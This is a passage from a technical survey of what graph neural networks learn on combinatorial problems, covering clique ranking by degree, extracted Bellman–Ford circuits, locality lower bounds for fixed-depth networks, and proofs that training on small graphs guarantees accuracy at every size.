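For maximum clique, examining the inside of the networks made an impressive result seem more modest. In *Learning to Rank*, Shoham, Haber and colleagues (2026) studied two published networks that score every vertex for belonging to a large clique. Training used no correct answers, only an objective that rewards edges between high-scoring vertices and penalises missing ones. The two networks behaved similarly, and the figures below are for the newer one.

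The synthetic test graphs contained planted cliques. To plant a clique, Shoham and colleagues took *k* vertices of a random graph with edge probability 1/2 and added every missing edge between them. Without a planted clique, the largest clique in such a graph on *n* vertices has about 2 log₂ *n* vertices, or about 20 if *n* is 1,000. Planting raises the degree of each chosen vertex by about *k*/2. Degrees in a 1,000-vertex graph vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, so members of a small planted clique are hard to spot by degree.

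Shoham and colleagues defined three levels of difficulty by which simple methods can recover the planted clique. A clique is easy if picking the vertices of highest degree recovers it at least 90% of the time. It is medium if this fails but repeatedly deleting the vertex of lowest degree works that often. It is hard if both fail. In theory, easy cliques have size of order √(*n* log *n*) and medium ones of order √*n*. A well-known conjecture holds that no efficient method can find much smaller cliques in large graphs.

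A decoder turns the network's scores into a clique. One decoder, top-*k*, builds the clique from the highest-scoring vertices. The other, least-probable removal, deletes the lowest-scoring vertex, computes new scores for the remaining graph, and repeats until only a clique is left. The ratios in the table are averages over graphs with 500 and 1,000 vertices.

| Level | Size of planted clique (1,000 vertices) | Approximation ratio, top-*k* | Approximation ratio, least-probable removal |
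|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62 or more | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 36 to 61 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 20 to 35 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With the second decoder, the network generalized well in most tests. Its results were similar on graphs of 100 to 2,000 vertices and depended little on which graphs it was trained on. On six collections of real graphs, a network trained on medium planted cliques had an average ratio of 0.96, compared with 0.81 for top-*k*. The same network also worked on sparse principal component analysis, the statistical problem of finding a small group of variables that share a pattern in noisy data. There it matched covariance thresholding, the leading method for cases of medium difficulty.

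The network appears to have learned mainly to rank vertices by degree, rather than anything more sophisticated about dense groups. A single direction accounted for over 95% of the variation in its vertex vectors, and the order of the vertices along that direction was nearly the same as their order by degree. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when they are identical, was 1.0 on all the synthetic graphs and between 0.86 and 0.94 on the real ones. The ranking was already present after the first of four layers, and a one-layer network performed comparably. In the statistical problem, the sum of a row of the data's covariance matrix takes the place of degree.

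A ranking by degree makes sense on a graph of any size, which explains why the network generalized so well. It also explains the ratios, since the difficulty levels are defined by the success of two degree-based methods. On medium graphs, the same trained network had a ratio of 0.55 with one decoder and 0.99 with the other, so much of the performance depended on the decoder. If the scores still follow degree as the graph shrinks, the network with the second decoder carries out a known heuristic, which repeatedly deletes the vertex of lowest degree.

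This would closely match a known method, but not an approximation algorithm with a useful guarantee. For example, a graph might have two separate parts, a clique of ten vertices and a complete bipartite graph with ten vertices on each side. The clique's vertices have degree 9 and all the others have degree 10. Repeatedly deleting the lowest-degree vertex therefore removes the clique first and ends with a single edge, for an approximation ratio of 2/10. Building a clique from the highest-degree vertices also gives just one edge. With *k* in place of ten, the ratio is 2/*k*, which approaches zero as the graph grows. Testing on random graphs with larger planted cliques would never reveal this, because planting a clique raises the degrees of its members.

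### Shortest paths: ten connections out of 18,240

The studies of satisfiability and clique networks mostly show what information the vectors contain, not which weights do the computing. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of connections that perform a task by themselves. Their method runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy, in which all edge lengths are zero and the starting point's label is swapped with that of the other vertices. It then estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference between the two outputs, and assembles complete paths from input to output through the connections that contribute most. Deleting everything except the circuit tests whether it is sufficient, and deleting only the circuit tests whether it is necessary.

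They applied this to a network with two rounds, each of which takes a minimum over neighbours, as Bellman–Ford does. They had trained it on a few graphs of at most six vertices, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 vertices. Ten of the network's 18,240 connections were enough, which is the theoretical minimum for two steps of Bellman–Ford. On the test graphs, this ten-connection circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network. Without the circuit, the error rose to about 21,900.

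This is much stronger evidence of a learned algorithm than a good score on large graphs, because it identifies the weights responsible and shows that the rest hardly matter. It covers only two steps, however, and the copy is slightly imprecise. In a variant of the experiment, the network had to learn for itself to keep the smaller of a vertex's own estimate *b* and the best offer *a* from its neighbours. It did so with the identity

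$$\min(a,b) = a - \max(a-b,\,0)$$

but the learned weights on *a* and *b* inside the maximum were 0.5905 and −0.6102, when an exact comparison needs them to be equal and opposite. The network can therefore make the wrong choice, at little cost, when the two values are within about 3% of each other.

He and colleagues also tracked how the circuit changed during training. After about 1,000 passes through the training data, the network already did well on the large test graphs, but the circuit they extracted had 73 connections. It had 31 after 2,000 passes and ten after 3,000. The three circuits had almost the same test error, so testing on larger graphs could not have distinguished them.

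In another experiment, the network also had to decide which vertices a breadth-first search would reach in two steps. It classified every vertex in the test graphs correctly, but it did so without a separate search. It computed a score of about 2.65 − 0.29*z*, where *z* is its internal value for the vertex's distance, and called the vertex reachable if the score was positive. This shortcut worked on the test graphs because vertices that are out of reach keep a very large placeholder distance. But breadth-first search ignores edge lengths, and the formula implies that the network will misclassify a reachable vertex if long edges push *z* above about 9. He and colleagues point out that even a large test set from outside the training distribution did not reveal the shortcut. The circuit shows that revealing it would take graphs with much longer edges rather than more vertices.

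Circuits are harder to interpret when the network is less accurate. He and colleagues trained one network on seven tasks with graphs of up to 16 vertices and tested it on graphs of 80. Accuracy barely changed for breadth-first search (99.9% at 16 vertices, 98.3% at 80) but fell from 81% to 48% for Prim's algorithm and from 71% to 36% for depth-first search. The circuits had hundreds of connections, and the researchers did not translate them into steps. They found that the circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman–Ford and Prim's algorithm, which all use edge lengths, overlapped considerably. Although Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford take different steps, the network's accuracy on the two was almost the same at 80 vertices (81.5% and 82.6%). It may therefore have learned one procedure for both, in which case its steps do not match those of at least one of them.

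## Can a network of fixed depth keep its approximation ratio as graphs grow?

The ten-connection circuit for shortest paths copies only two steps of Bellman–Ford, so it cannot find a shortest path with more than two edges. Every network with a fixed number of rounds *L* has a similar limit, because nothing more than *L* edges away can affect a vertex's vector. More training or longer vectors will not change that. Computer scientists began to study this restriction in the 1980s because it also applies to computers that can exchange messages only with their direct neighbours.

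### Networks as local distributed algorithms

In the standard model of such a system, called LOCAL, each vertex is a computer with its own identifier. In every round it can send messages of any length to its neighbours and carry out any computation on what it has received. Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer (2010), in *Local Computation*, point out that *k* rounds are equivalent to showing each vertex everything within *k* edges and having it compute its output from that alone. A message-passing network is a weaker version of the same system because its messages are vectors of fixed length and its computations are learned functions. So if no *k*-round LOCAL algorithm can guarantee a given approximation ratio, no *k*-round network can guarantee it either, whatever its weights.

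A distributed algorithm is local if its number of rounds does not grow with the graph. In 2019, Sato, Yamada and Kashima worked out which ratios such algorithms, and therefore networks of fixed depth, can guarantee (*Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*). They assumed that no vertex has more than Δ neighbours and that each vertex starts with only its degree, without an identifier or a random number. But they let each vertex number its edges and send different messages along them, which standard message-passing networks cannot do.

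Even so, the best ratio these networks can guarantee is 2 for vertex cover and Δ + 1 for the minimum dominating set, the smallest set such that every vertex is in it or has a neighbour in it. For the maximum matching, the largest set of edges that share no ends, they cannot guarantee any ratio above 0.

Symmetrical graphs show why. In a cycle with an even number of vertices, suppose each vertex numbers its clockwise edge 1 and its other edge 2. All vertices then hold the same vector after every round, so the network has to put all of them in the cover, although every second vertex would be enough. In a complete graph with Δ + 1 vertices, any single vertex is a dominating set, but with a similarly symmetrical numbering the network returns all Δ + 1. For matching, the network can choose only all or none of the cycle's edges, and it has to choose none because all of them together are not a matching.

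A ratio of 2 for vertex cover is as good as that of the simple matching-based algorithm, but a ratio of Δ + 1 for dominating set is no better than taking every vertex. The guarantees improve to (Δ + 1)/2 for dominating set and 2/(Δ + 1) for matching if the network also receives a weak 2-colouring as input. This colouring gives each vertex one of two colours so that at least one of its neighbours has the other colour, and a breadth-first search can compute it quickly.

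Random starting numbers help more. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020) proved in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks* that networks given these numbers can come close to the best ratios of polynomial-time algorithms on both problems. This guarantee holds with high probability rather than always (*Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, 2026). The worst of the earlier limits therefore came from symmetry rather than from the short distance information travels.

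The 2019 guarantees allow the network to depend on the maximum degree Δ. A network built for Δ = 5 can keep an approximation ratio of 2 on graphs with a billion vertices, as long as no vertex has more than five neighbours. But in preferential-attachment graphs, on which He and Vitercik trained their networks, the hubs keep gaining neighbours as the graph grows, so no fixed Δ works for graphs of every size.

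### Why vertex cover can need more rounds

No network of fixed depth can guarantee a constant ratio for vertex cover if degrees are unlimited. For every *k*, Kuhn and colleagues construct graphs on which every *k*-round algorithm has an approximation ratio of at least order

$$\frac{\Delta^{1/(k+1)}}{k}$$

where Δ is again the largest degree. With *k* fixed, this grows without limit as Δ grows. To keep the ratio constant, the number of rounds has to increase at least in proportion to log Δ / log log Δ. Identifiers and random numbers don't help, and the same bounds hold for dominating set and matching.

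Coupette and Lenzen (2020), in *A Breezing Proof of the KMW Bound*, give a simpler version of the proof. The idea is to build a graph in which the vertices that belong in a good cover look exactly like neighbours that do not. For one round, four groups of vertices are enough:

| Group | Vertices | Neighbours of each vertex |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 1,000 | 1 in C1, 10 in C2 |
| C1 | 100 | 10 in C0, 1 in C3 |
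| C2 | 100 | 100 in C0 |
| C3 | 10 | 10 in C1 |

C1 and C2 together touch every edge, so OPT is at most 200. If all vertices start with the same number, then after one round each vertex's state depends only on how many neighbours it has, which is 11 in both C0 and C1. The network must therefore take all 1,100 vertices in these two groups or leave the edges between them uncovered.

With random starting numbers, the network can treat vertices in the two groups differently only by chance. Each vertex in C0 has the same probability of joining the cover as each vertex in C1. Since at least one end of every edge between C0 and C1 must join, that probability is at least 1/2. The network therefore takes at least 550 vertices on average, or 2.75 times OPT. If every group is a hundredth the size of its larger neighbour instead of a tenth, with the degrees changed to match, the ratio is at least 25.

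A second round would distinguish the groups, because most neighbours of a C0 vertex have 100 neighbours, while those of a C1 vertex have at most 11. Adding more groups hides this difference from two-round algorithms, adding still more hides it from three-round algorithms, and so on. The construction must also avoid short cycles, which might reveal which group a vertex is in. Most of the proof shows that the two neighbourhoods then match exactly.

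The bound has limited practical importance because it grows slowly with the number of vertices *n*. The required number of rounds grows at least like √(log *n* / log log *n*), which is about 2 for a million vertices and 3 for a trillion, ignoring an unknown constant. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a ten-round network will fail on a test graph with 1,000 vertices. The bound is also tight in Δ, since Coupette and Lenzen cite an algorithm with a ratio just above 2 whose number of rounds grows only like log Δ / log log Δ.

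### A barrier on typical random graphs

The graphs in that proof are carefully built and unlikely to occur by chance. *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks (GNN)* (Gamarnik, 2023) describes a limit that holds on nearly all large random graphs of a certain kind. Gamarnik wrote the paper as a comment on the dispute over the physics-inspired network of Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, and sided with their critics.

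The problem is to find a maximum independent set in a random graph with *n* vertices, each of degree *d*. When *d* is large, the largest independent set has about 2*n*(log *d*)/*d* vertices, and a plain greedy algorithm finds one about half that size. No known efficient algorithm does substantially better. Gamarnik concludes that a network whose depth does not grow with *n* can't do substantially better either, whatever its update functions and the length of its vectors.

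The reason is the overlap gap property. If two independent sets in the same graph are both close enough to the largest possible size, they share either many vertices or few, never an intermediate number. Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan first proved this for sets above about 85% of the optimum. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág later used a version with many sets to lower the limit for local algorithms to 50%.

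*The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) explains that such gaps usually stop algorithms that are stable, meaning a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. Networks of fixed depth are stable. In a large random graph of this kind, almost all vertices have identical surroundings, so the network needs random starting numbers to choose between them. If it runs twice with the same numbers, it returns the same set both times. If the second run's numbers are then replaced one vertex at a time, each replacement can change only decisions within *L* edges, so the overlap between the two sets changes by a tiny fraction. Once all the numbers are new, the two sets have little in common. At some point the overlap must therefore have been intermediate, which the gap rules out if both sets were close to the optimum.

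This strong result has little bearing on the experiments in the dispute, because the proofs need large degrees and the experiments used degrees of 3 and 5. Gamarnik acknowledges that nobody has established the gap for degrees as small as 5. At degree 3, the improved network found sets much larger than half of OPT. Gamarnik also leaves open whether a more sophisticated network could beat the degree-based greedy algorithm on such graphs.

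The argument also requires the update functions to be fixed before the graph is drawn, because functions chosen for a known graph could store its best independent set. A network trained on small graphs meets this condition. But the weights of the physics-inspired network can reflect distant parts of the graph it is solving, so it is less clear that the limit applies to that network.

The barrier does not appear in every problem. For Max-Cut on sparse random graphs with a large average degree, iterative message-passing methods come close to the optimum, and researchers conjecture that there is no overlap gap. A gap does exist for a version of Max-Cut in which each edge joins an even number of vertices, at least four, and counts as cut if an odd number of them are in the first group. Networks of fixed depth stay measurably below the optimum on this version when the average degree is large.

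### Scores that settle and distances that do not

Some tasks need only a fixed number of rounds on graphs of any size. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* gives the example of PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages. In each round, a vertex's new score is a base value plus ξ times the average of its neighbours' scores, where ξ is below 1. If two sets of starting scores differ by at most 1 at any vertex, they differ by at most ξ after one round and by at most ξ^*K* after *K* rounds. One of these sets can be the final scores, which further rounds leave unchanged, so the same bound applies to the error. With ξ = 0.85, the error is below 0.01 after 29 rounds on a graph of any size, because 0.85²⁹ ≈ 0.009. Distant vertices still influence the score, but too little to matter.

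Computing exact shortest distances, by contrast, can take more rounds as the graph grows. On a path of 1,024 vertices, information from one end needs 1,023 rounds to reach the other. Suppose a network with 29 rounds must give each vertex's distance from the left end. All vertices more than 29 edges from both ends have identical surroundings within that range, so they get the same answer, although their true distances range from 30 to 993. The answer that minimizes the largest factor of error is about 173, which is still wrong by a factor of nearly 6 at both extremes.

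A test on larger graphs can miss this if the task requires information from only a few edges away. In the experiments in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, networks learned two or three steps of Bellman–Ford, and their errors were no higher on graphs of 1,024 vertices than on graphs of 64. But on the 1,024-vertex path, two steps give the true distance for only three vertices and leave the other 1,021 with a placeholder.

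The choice of graphs can also hide the limit. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi measured the distance from the start of a search to the farthest vertex in a standard benchmark's random graphs. It averaged between 2.6 and 4.1 edges on graphs of 16 to 800 vertices, so five or six rounds are enough for information to cross most of these graphs. In networks of triangles between random points, the average was 17 at 800 vertices, and in their mazes it was as high as 403.

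### Repeating one learned round

A network can avoid the limits of fixed depth by repeating the same learned round more often on larger graphs, as NeuroSAT did. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), an early study of this idea, trained recurrent networks to solve easy problems in a few steps, then solved harder ones by running the networks for more steps. Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Recurrent GNNs for algorithm learning*, applied the idea to graph algorithms, training on small graphs and testing on larger ones. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi say that this network and a later design extrapolate to paths of a thousand vertices or more, which no network with a few dozen rounds could handle.

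The network then needs a rule for when to stop. In the benchmark that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used, the standard networks run for exactly as many steps as the reference algorithm took. This is convenient for testing, but in breadth-first search it gives the network the distance to the farthest vertex, which a user would not know in advance. A vertex cover is easy to check, so a network for that problem can stop as soon as it has a valid one. Shortest paths have no such check at a single vertex, because information about a shorter route may not have arrived yet from distant vertices. On a graph with *n* vertices and no negative lengths, *n* − 1 rounds of Bellman–Ford are always enough, but most graphs need far fewer, so the network must be able to keep running without making a finished answer worse.

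Trained networks often fail to keep their approximation ratio as graphs grow. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) tested networks that repeat one block of layers to decide which vertices of a graph are connected. In training, the graphs had 128 vertices and the networks ran two, three or four loops. On new graphs, accuracy first rose with extra loops, as information spread through each connected part, and then fell as the networks began to report connections that did not exist. Training with more loops widened the range of loop counts that worked well. That range has no upper limit on a connected graph, where false connections are impossible.

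The effect of a small error depends on how later rounds change it. Suppose each round adds an error of at most δ and multiplies the existing error by a factor *c*. With *c* = 0.85, as in PageRank, the total error never exceeds δ/0.15, or about 6.7δ. With *c* = 1, as in adding up distances, it can reach 1,023δ at the far end of the path. Even so, an error of 1% per edge still gives a distance within 1% of the true one. With *c* = 1.01, an early error grows about 26,000-fold over 1,023 rounds. A slight mistake in a learned weight can cause this growth, yet be unnoticeable on graphs that need only five rounds.

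The six breadth-first search networks that marked vertices as reached too early failed for a related reason. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that the vectors carried from step to step drifted from their usual values when vertices had unusually many neighbours. When they set one network's input to about 13 neighbours for every vertex, it went wrong after 48 steps, compared with 16 steps for about 15 neighbours and two steps for 24. Clearing the vectors every four steps, while keeping the record of reached vertices, repaired five of the six networks without retraining.

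The training graphs did little to prevent such drift, since 99% of these graphs were at most five steps deep. Adding 200 dense graphs to the 6,000 training graphs removed the failures. But this does not fix the problem with repeated rounds in general, because some copies of the benchmark's own networks, which do not receive degrees as input, also marked vertices too early. One began doing so at step 18 on triangulated graphs with 1,600 vertices.

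Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, prevent errors from building up by rounding every value to 0 or 1 after each round, which removes small errors before they can reach a neighbour. They acknowledge that this limits the size of the graph, because a vector of fixed length can hold only a limited amount of information. With ten bits, for example, a network can give different identifiers to at most 1,024 vertices.

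Ordinary numerical formats have similar limits. In a common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, so a network that counts edges in this format could not measure a path longer than 2,048 edges. With 32 bits, the same happens only at about 16.8 million. At current test sizes, running the network for too few steps is probably the bigger problem. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) found that in networks that carry information over long distances, stopping after a limited number of steps caused most of the error. Running to the end with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers changed the results only slightly.

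### Claims that a fixed depth rules out

A network of fixed depth cannot fully reproduce an algorithm whose decision at one vertex may depend on arbitrarily distant parts of the graph. This rules out complete versions of breadth-first search, Bellman–Ford, and the matching-based 2-approximation for vertex cover. Suppose the vertex cover algorithm runs on a path and always picks the leftmost available edge. It returns all the vertices if their number is even, but leaves out the last one if their number is odd. No network of fixed depth can do this on long paths, because the last vertex has the same surroundings in both cases.

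The network could still take every vertex except the two ends, which gives a valid cover with a ratio below 2. Failing to copy the algorithm therefore does not imply a worse ratio. However, a network of fixed depth cannot guarantee any constant ratio for vertex cover on all graphs, including the factor of 2. Such a network can learn a 2-approximation only for a restricted class of graphs, such as those with a stated maximum degree. He and Vitercik's network avoids this restriction by repeating its step until the cover is complete, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it has learned that step.

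## Can training on small graphs prove that a network is right at every size?

Training on small graphs can prove this for a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a low enough training loss on a few tiny graphs guarantees accurate distances on graphs of any size. The guarantee requires a network that resembles the algorithm, specially chosen training graphs, and a penalty on the number of nonzero weights.

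### Eight paths that fix five weights

Bellman–Ford's distance estimates begin at 0 for the start and at β for every other vertex. Here β is a number larger than all the edge lengths put together, which stands for "not reached yet". In symbols, one step replaces the estimate $x_v$ of each vertex *v* with

$$x'_v = \min_{u}\,(x_u + w_{uv})$$

where *u* ranges over *v* and its neighbours, and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between them. The length from a vertex to itself is 0, so a vertex can keep its old estimate. On the path A–B–C with lengths 3 and 4, the estimates go from 0, β, β to 0, 3, β and then to 0, 3, 7. After *K* steps, each vertex holds the length of the shortest path that reaches it with at most *K* edges.

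The network has the same outline. In each round, a small feedforward network (a stack of layers without message passing) processes each neighbour's vector together with the length of the connecting edge. The vertex takes the minimum of the results, and a second feedforward network combines it with the vertex's old vector. The minimum is built in, but the network has to learn everything else, including the addition.

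The simplest version has one round and five weights, *a*, *b*, *c*, *p* and *q*:

$$x'_v = \sigma\Big(c\,\min_{u}\,\sigma(a\,x_u + b\,w_{uv} + p) + q\Big)$$

Here σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula is exactly a Bellman–Ford step if *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 and *p* = *q* = 0. Other settings also work, such as *a* = *b* = 2 and *c* = 1/2, because only the products *ac* and *bc* matter.

Nerem and colleagues show that eight paths are enough to train this network. Four of them have a single edge, of length 2, 4, 6 or 8. On such a path with length ℓ, the far end should go from β to ℓ. Its new value is

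$$\sigma\big(c\,\min\{\sigma(a\beta + p),\ \sigma(b\ell + p)\} + q\big)$$

If the minimum is the first term, the result does not depend on ℓ, so it can be correct for only one of the four lengths. The same is true if the second term is zero. That leaves at least two lengths for which the result is *cb*ℓ + *cp* + *q*. This is a straight line in ℓ that equals ℓ for at least two lengths, so it equals ℓ everywhere, which means *cb* = 1 and *cp* + *q* = 0. The other four paths have a second edge of length 0 and start after the first step, when the middle vertex already holds its distance. By the same argument, *ca* = 1.

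The result also tolerates small errors. If every value on the eight paths is within ε/20 of the correct one, then on any graph a vertex whose correct value is *d* gets a value between (1 − ε)*d* − ε and (1 + ε)*d* + ε. For example, if the training errors are at most 0.005, then ε is 0.1 and a distance of 50 is guaranteed to come out between 44.9 and 55.1.

### Why the fewest weights must form the algorithm

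A realistic network has thousands of weights, and a few paths cannot determine them all. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant η times the number of non-zero weights. Their main theorem covers networks with *L* rounds that learn *K* steps of Bellman–Ford, where *L* is at least *K* and each feedforward network has *m* layers.

The proof begins by showing that *mL* + *mK* + *K* non-zero weights are enough. Most of these weights pass a single number through one layer. The last *K* are needed because each Bellman–Ford step takes two numbers, the neighbour's estimate and the edge length. If *m*, *L* and *K* are all 2, the total is ten, as in the ten-connection circuit described earlier.

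Two of the training graphs rule out using fewer non-zero weights. One is a single edge of length 1, whose ends must finish with the values 0 and 1. If any layer of an update network had only zero weights, both ends would get the same vector in that round and could never differ afterwards. Each of the *m* layers in each of the *L* update networks therefore needs at least one non-zero weight, which accounts for *mL* of the required weights.

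The other graph is a kind of ladder with two chains of *K* + 1 vertices. Edges along a chain have length 0, and edges that cross to the next place on the other chain have length 1. From one end of the first chain, the distance is 0 to the far end of that chain and 1 to the far end of the second. The chains differ only in their starting values, and this difference can advance only one place per round. To advance it, a round must use both the neighbours' estimates, which carry the difference, and the edge lengths, which distinguish straight edges from crossing ones. The network therefore needs *K* such rounds with *m* + 1 weights each, which accounts for *mK* + *K*.

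The constant η has to be small enough that omitting a necessary weight always increases the loss. Let *M* be the total number of vertices over which training averages the error. Giving the same value to two vertices whose correct values differ by 1 adds at least 1/*M* to the average error. Nerem and colleagues choose η so that the penalty for all *mL* + *mK* + *K* weights is below 1/(2*M*), which is less than the error this mistake adds. Each unnecessary weight adds η to the loss. A network whose loss is within some ε < η of the minimum must therefore have exactly *mL* + *mK* + *K* non-zero weights.

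With so few weights, each of the *K* rounds that pass messages reduces to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u}\big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\,w_{uv}\big)$$

This is a Bellman–Ford step apart from the two scaling factors $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$. It would be harmless for one round to double every value and the next to halve it, but a round could also give its edges too much weight, which would make the distances wrong. The remaining training graphs are paths of *K* + 1 edges, most of length 0, with one long edge in a different position each time. They expose any round that gives its edges the wrong weight. By the theorem, every *K*-step distance is then correct to within a fraction *M*ε on every graph whose edge lengths total less than β. No training graph needs more than 2*K* + 2 vertices.

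### A flat error curve without the exact algorithm

In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, because gradient descent cannot minimise a count of non-zero weights, which does not change gradually. Penalising the sum also pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They trained two-round networks on two steps of Bellman–Ford, using the theorem's graphs and eight more paths of three or five vertices. The 200 test graphs were cycles of three or four vertices, complete graphs with up to 200 vertices, and dense random graphs. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The penalised network's final loss was also low enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

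They then tested both kinds of network on sparse random graphs with an average degree of 5. They ran each network once, for two steps, and three times in succession, for six steps in total.

| Network | 100 vertices | 500 vertices | 1,000 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, two steps | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| No penalty, six steps | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Penalty, two steps | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
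| Penalty, six steps | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

Over two steps, the unpenalised network's error is about 0.02 at every size. This does not show that the network has learned the algorithm, even with a little noise, because any fixed two-round rule should have a nearly constant error on sparse random graphs like these. Repeating the step reveals much more. At 1,000 vertices, the unpenalised network's error is five times the penalised network's over two steps and 23 times over six. Changing the family of graphs also raised the error more than changing the size did, since networks trained without the penalty had an error of 0.288 on the mixed test set.

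The theorem covers only *K* steps. In their 2025 preprint, Nerem and colleagues described the trained networks as exactly implementing Bellman–Ford, but the published abstract limits the claim to *K* steps. On the 1,024-vertex path of the previous section, a two-step network would have to run 512 times. If each run can be off by 1%, the guarantee allows the final distance to be off by a factor of about 163. The penalised network's errors did not build up over three runs, but computing complete shortest paths on graphs of every size would require a perfect copy of the step.

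### Covering every graph with finitely many examples

The sparsity argument applies only to Bellman–Ford. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* contains a more general theorem, which depends on limiting how sensitive the network is to its input.

Suppose we have a measure of distance between inputs, where an input is a graph together with one of its vertices. A function has bounded sensitivity, or is Lipschitz, if its outputs on any two inputs differ by at most a constant *B* times the distance between them. For example, *K* steps of Bellman–Ford have bounded sensitivity. Changing every edge length by at most 0.1 changes a *K*-step distance by at most 0.1*K*, because the path has at most *K* edges.

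Suppose also that the training set is finite and every input is within some small distance *r* of a training example. The network's error on a new input then has three parts: the change in the network's output between the new input and the nearest example, the error on that example, and the change in the correct answer between the two. If *B* is 5 for both the network and the algorithm, *r* is 0.01, and the error on every example is at most 0.02, then the error on any input is at most 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.12.

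The training loss includes a penalty to keep the network's sensitivity low. The penalty applies whenever a computable upper bound on that sensitivity exceeds the algorithm's sensitivity. For an ordinary feedforward network, one such bound is found by taking the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplying these factors together. The loss must also be very low if there are many examples, because a large error on one example may barely raise the average.

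Finitely many examples can cover graphs of unlimited size if the network has a fixed number of rounds and bounded inputs, and its vertices take averages, minima or maxima of their neighbours' vectors. Averaging, for example, gives the same result for a vertex with a million neighbours, 30% of them holding 0 and the rest 1, as for a vertex with ten neighbours in those proportions. The theorem therefore applies to a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps, to the PageRank scores of the previous section, and to many problems that dynamic programming solves by building up answers from smaller subproblems.

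One of these problems is knapsack, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Knapsack is NP-hard. The standard dynamic program for it amounts to finding a shortest path in a graph with one layer per item, so a network with one round per item can run it. But the number of items has to stay fixed while the weight limit grows, and knapsack with a fixed number of items is no longer NP-hard.

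For Bellman–Ford, a separate argument reduces the training set to *K* + 1 paths. Its penalty is a weighted sum of absolute values, so gradient descent can be applied directly to the theorem's loss. If that loss is within ε < 1/2 of its minimum, each *K*-step distance *d* is correct to within ε(*d* + 1) on every graph. For example, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.51 in a distance of 50. The argument requires the network to have exactly *K* rounds and its aggregation to produce a single number. η and the edge lengths in the training graphs grow exponentially with *K*. Even if the lengths only doubled with each additional step, after about 24 steps they would exceed the range in which 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every integer exactly.

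Experiments with two and three steps compared the theorem's penalty with two simpler ones. With the theorem's penalty, the test error was 0.0032 or 0.0033 at every size from 64 to 1,024 vertices. With a plain sum of absolute values, it was between 0.005 and 0.006. With a sum of squares, it ranged from 0.013 to 0.037 and varied a lot between runs. The error didn't increase steadily with size under any of the three penalties, so here too the amount of error was more informative than how it changed with size.

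### What the covering argument leaves out

Standard message-passing networks cannot do some tasks whatever the training data, such as finding the total length of a minimum spanning tree. Suppose six vertices form a ring of edges of length 1, and each also has an edge of length 10 to the vertex opposite. In a second graph, the short edges form two separate triangles, and each vertex has an edge of length 10 to its counterpart in the other triangle. Every vertex in both graphs has two short edges and one long one. If all the vertices in both graphs start with the same number, their vectors stay identical in every round, so the network gives the same answer for both graphs. But the minimum spanning tree has length 5 in the first graph and 14 in the second.

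A network also cannot compute shortest paths unless the input marks the starting vertex. In the experiments, the error on sparse random graphs with 64 vertices was 0.97 without the mark and 0.0035 with it. Marking one vertex is not enough for spanning trees in general, but a more expressive design that marks each vertex in turn can handle them.

The covering argument also fails for some tasks that networks can carry out, such as finding a vertex's degree by adding up a 1 from each neighbour. In a complete graph, the degree is one less than the number of vertices, so complete graphs of different sizes have degrees that differ by at least 1. If the degree has bounded sensitivity *B*, these graphs must be at least 1/*B* apart. For *r* below 1/*B*, each of the infinitely many complete graphs therefore needs its own training example. This obstacle disappears if the maximum degree is bounded.

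The degree may still be learnable. If a network's only adjustable weight multiplies the sum over neighbours, a single example with at least one edge determines that weight. The lack of a finite cover rules out only this proof, and another might work, as the sparsity argument does for Bellman–Ford.

The general theorem proves that a suitable training set exists but does not construct one, and finding a cover could take a lot of computation. Like the sparsity theorem, it assumes that the loss is low and doesn't show that gradient descent will achieve this.

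### Learning one instruction at a time

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues do prove that training succeeds for their networks, which round every value to 0 or 1 after each round. They break an algorithm into small instructions, each specifying what a vertex should write if a certain part of its memory holds a certain pattern of bits. They train a feedforward network on these instructions rather than on graphs, and every vertex then uses the trained network in every round.

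The network adds up the bits from each vertex's neighbours, so two messages in the same slot would garble each other. To prevent this, no two neighbours of a vertex may write in the same slot. If no vertex has more than *D* neighbours, each vertex has at most *D*² others within two edges, so *D*² + 1 slots are enough.

Their main theorem applies to every algorithm in the LOCAL model whose messages and memory have a fixed maximum size, on graphs with maximum degree *D*. The trained network carries out the algorithm without error, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of training examples grows in proportion to the sizes of the memory and messages and to *D*².

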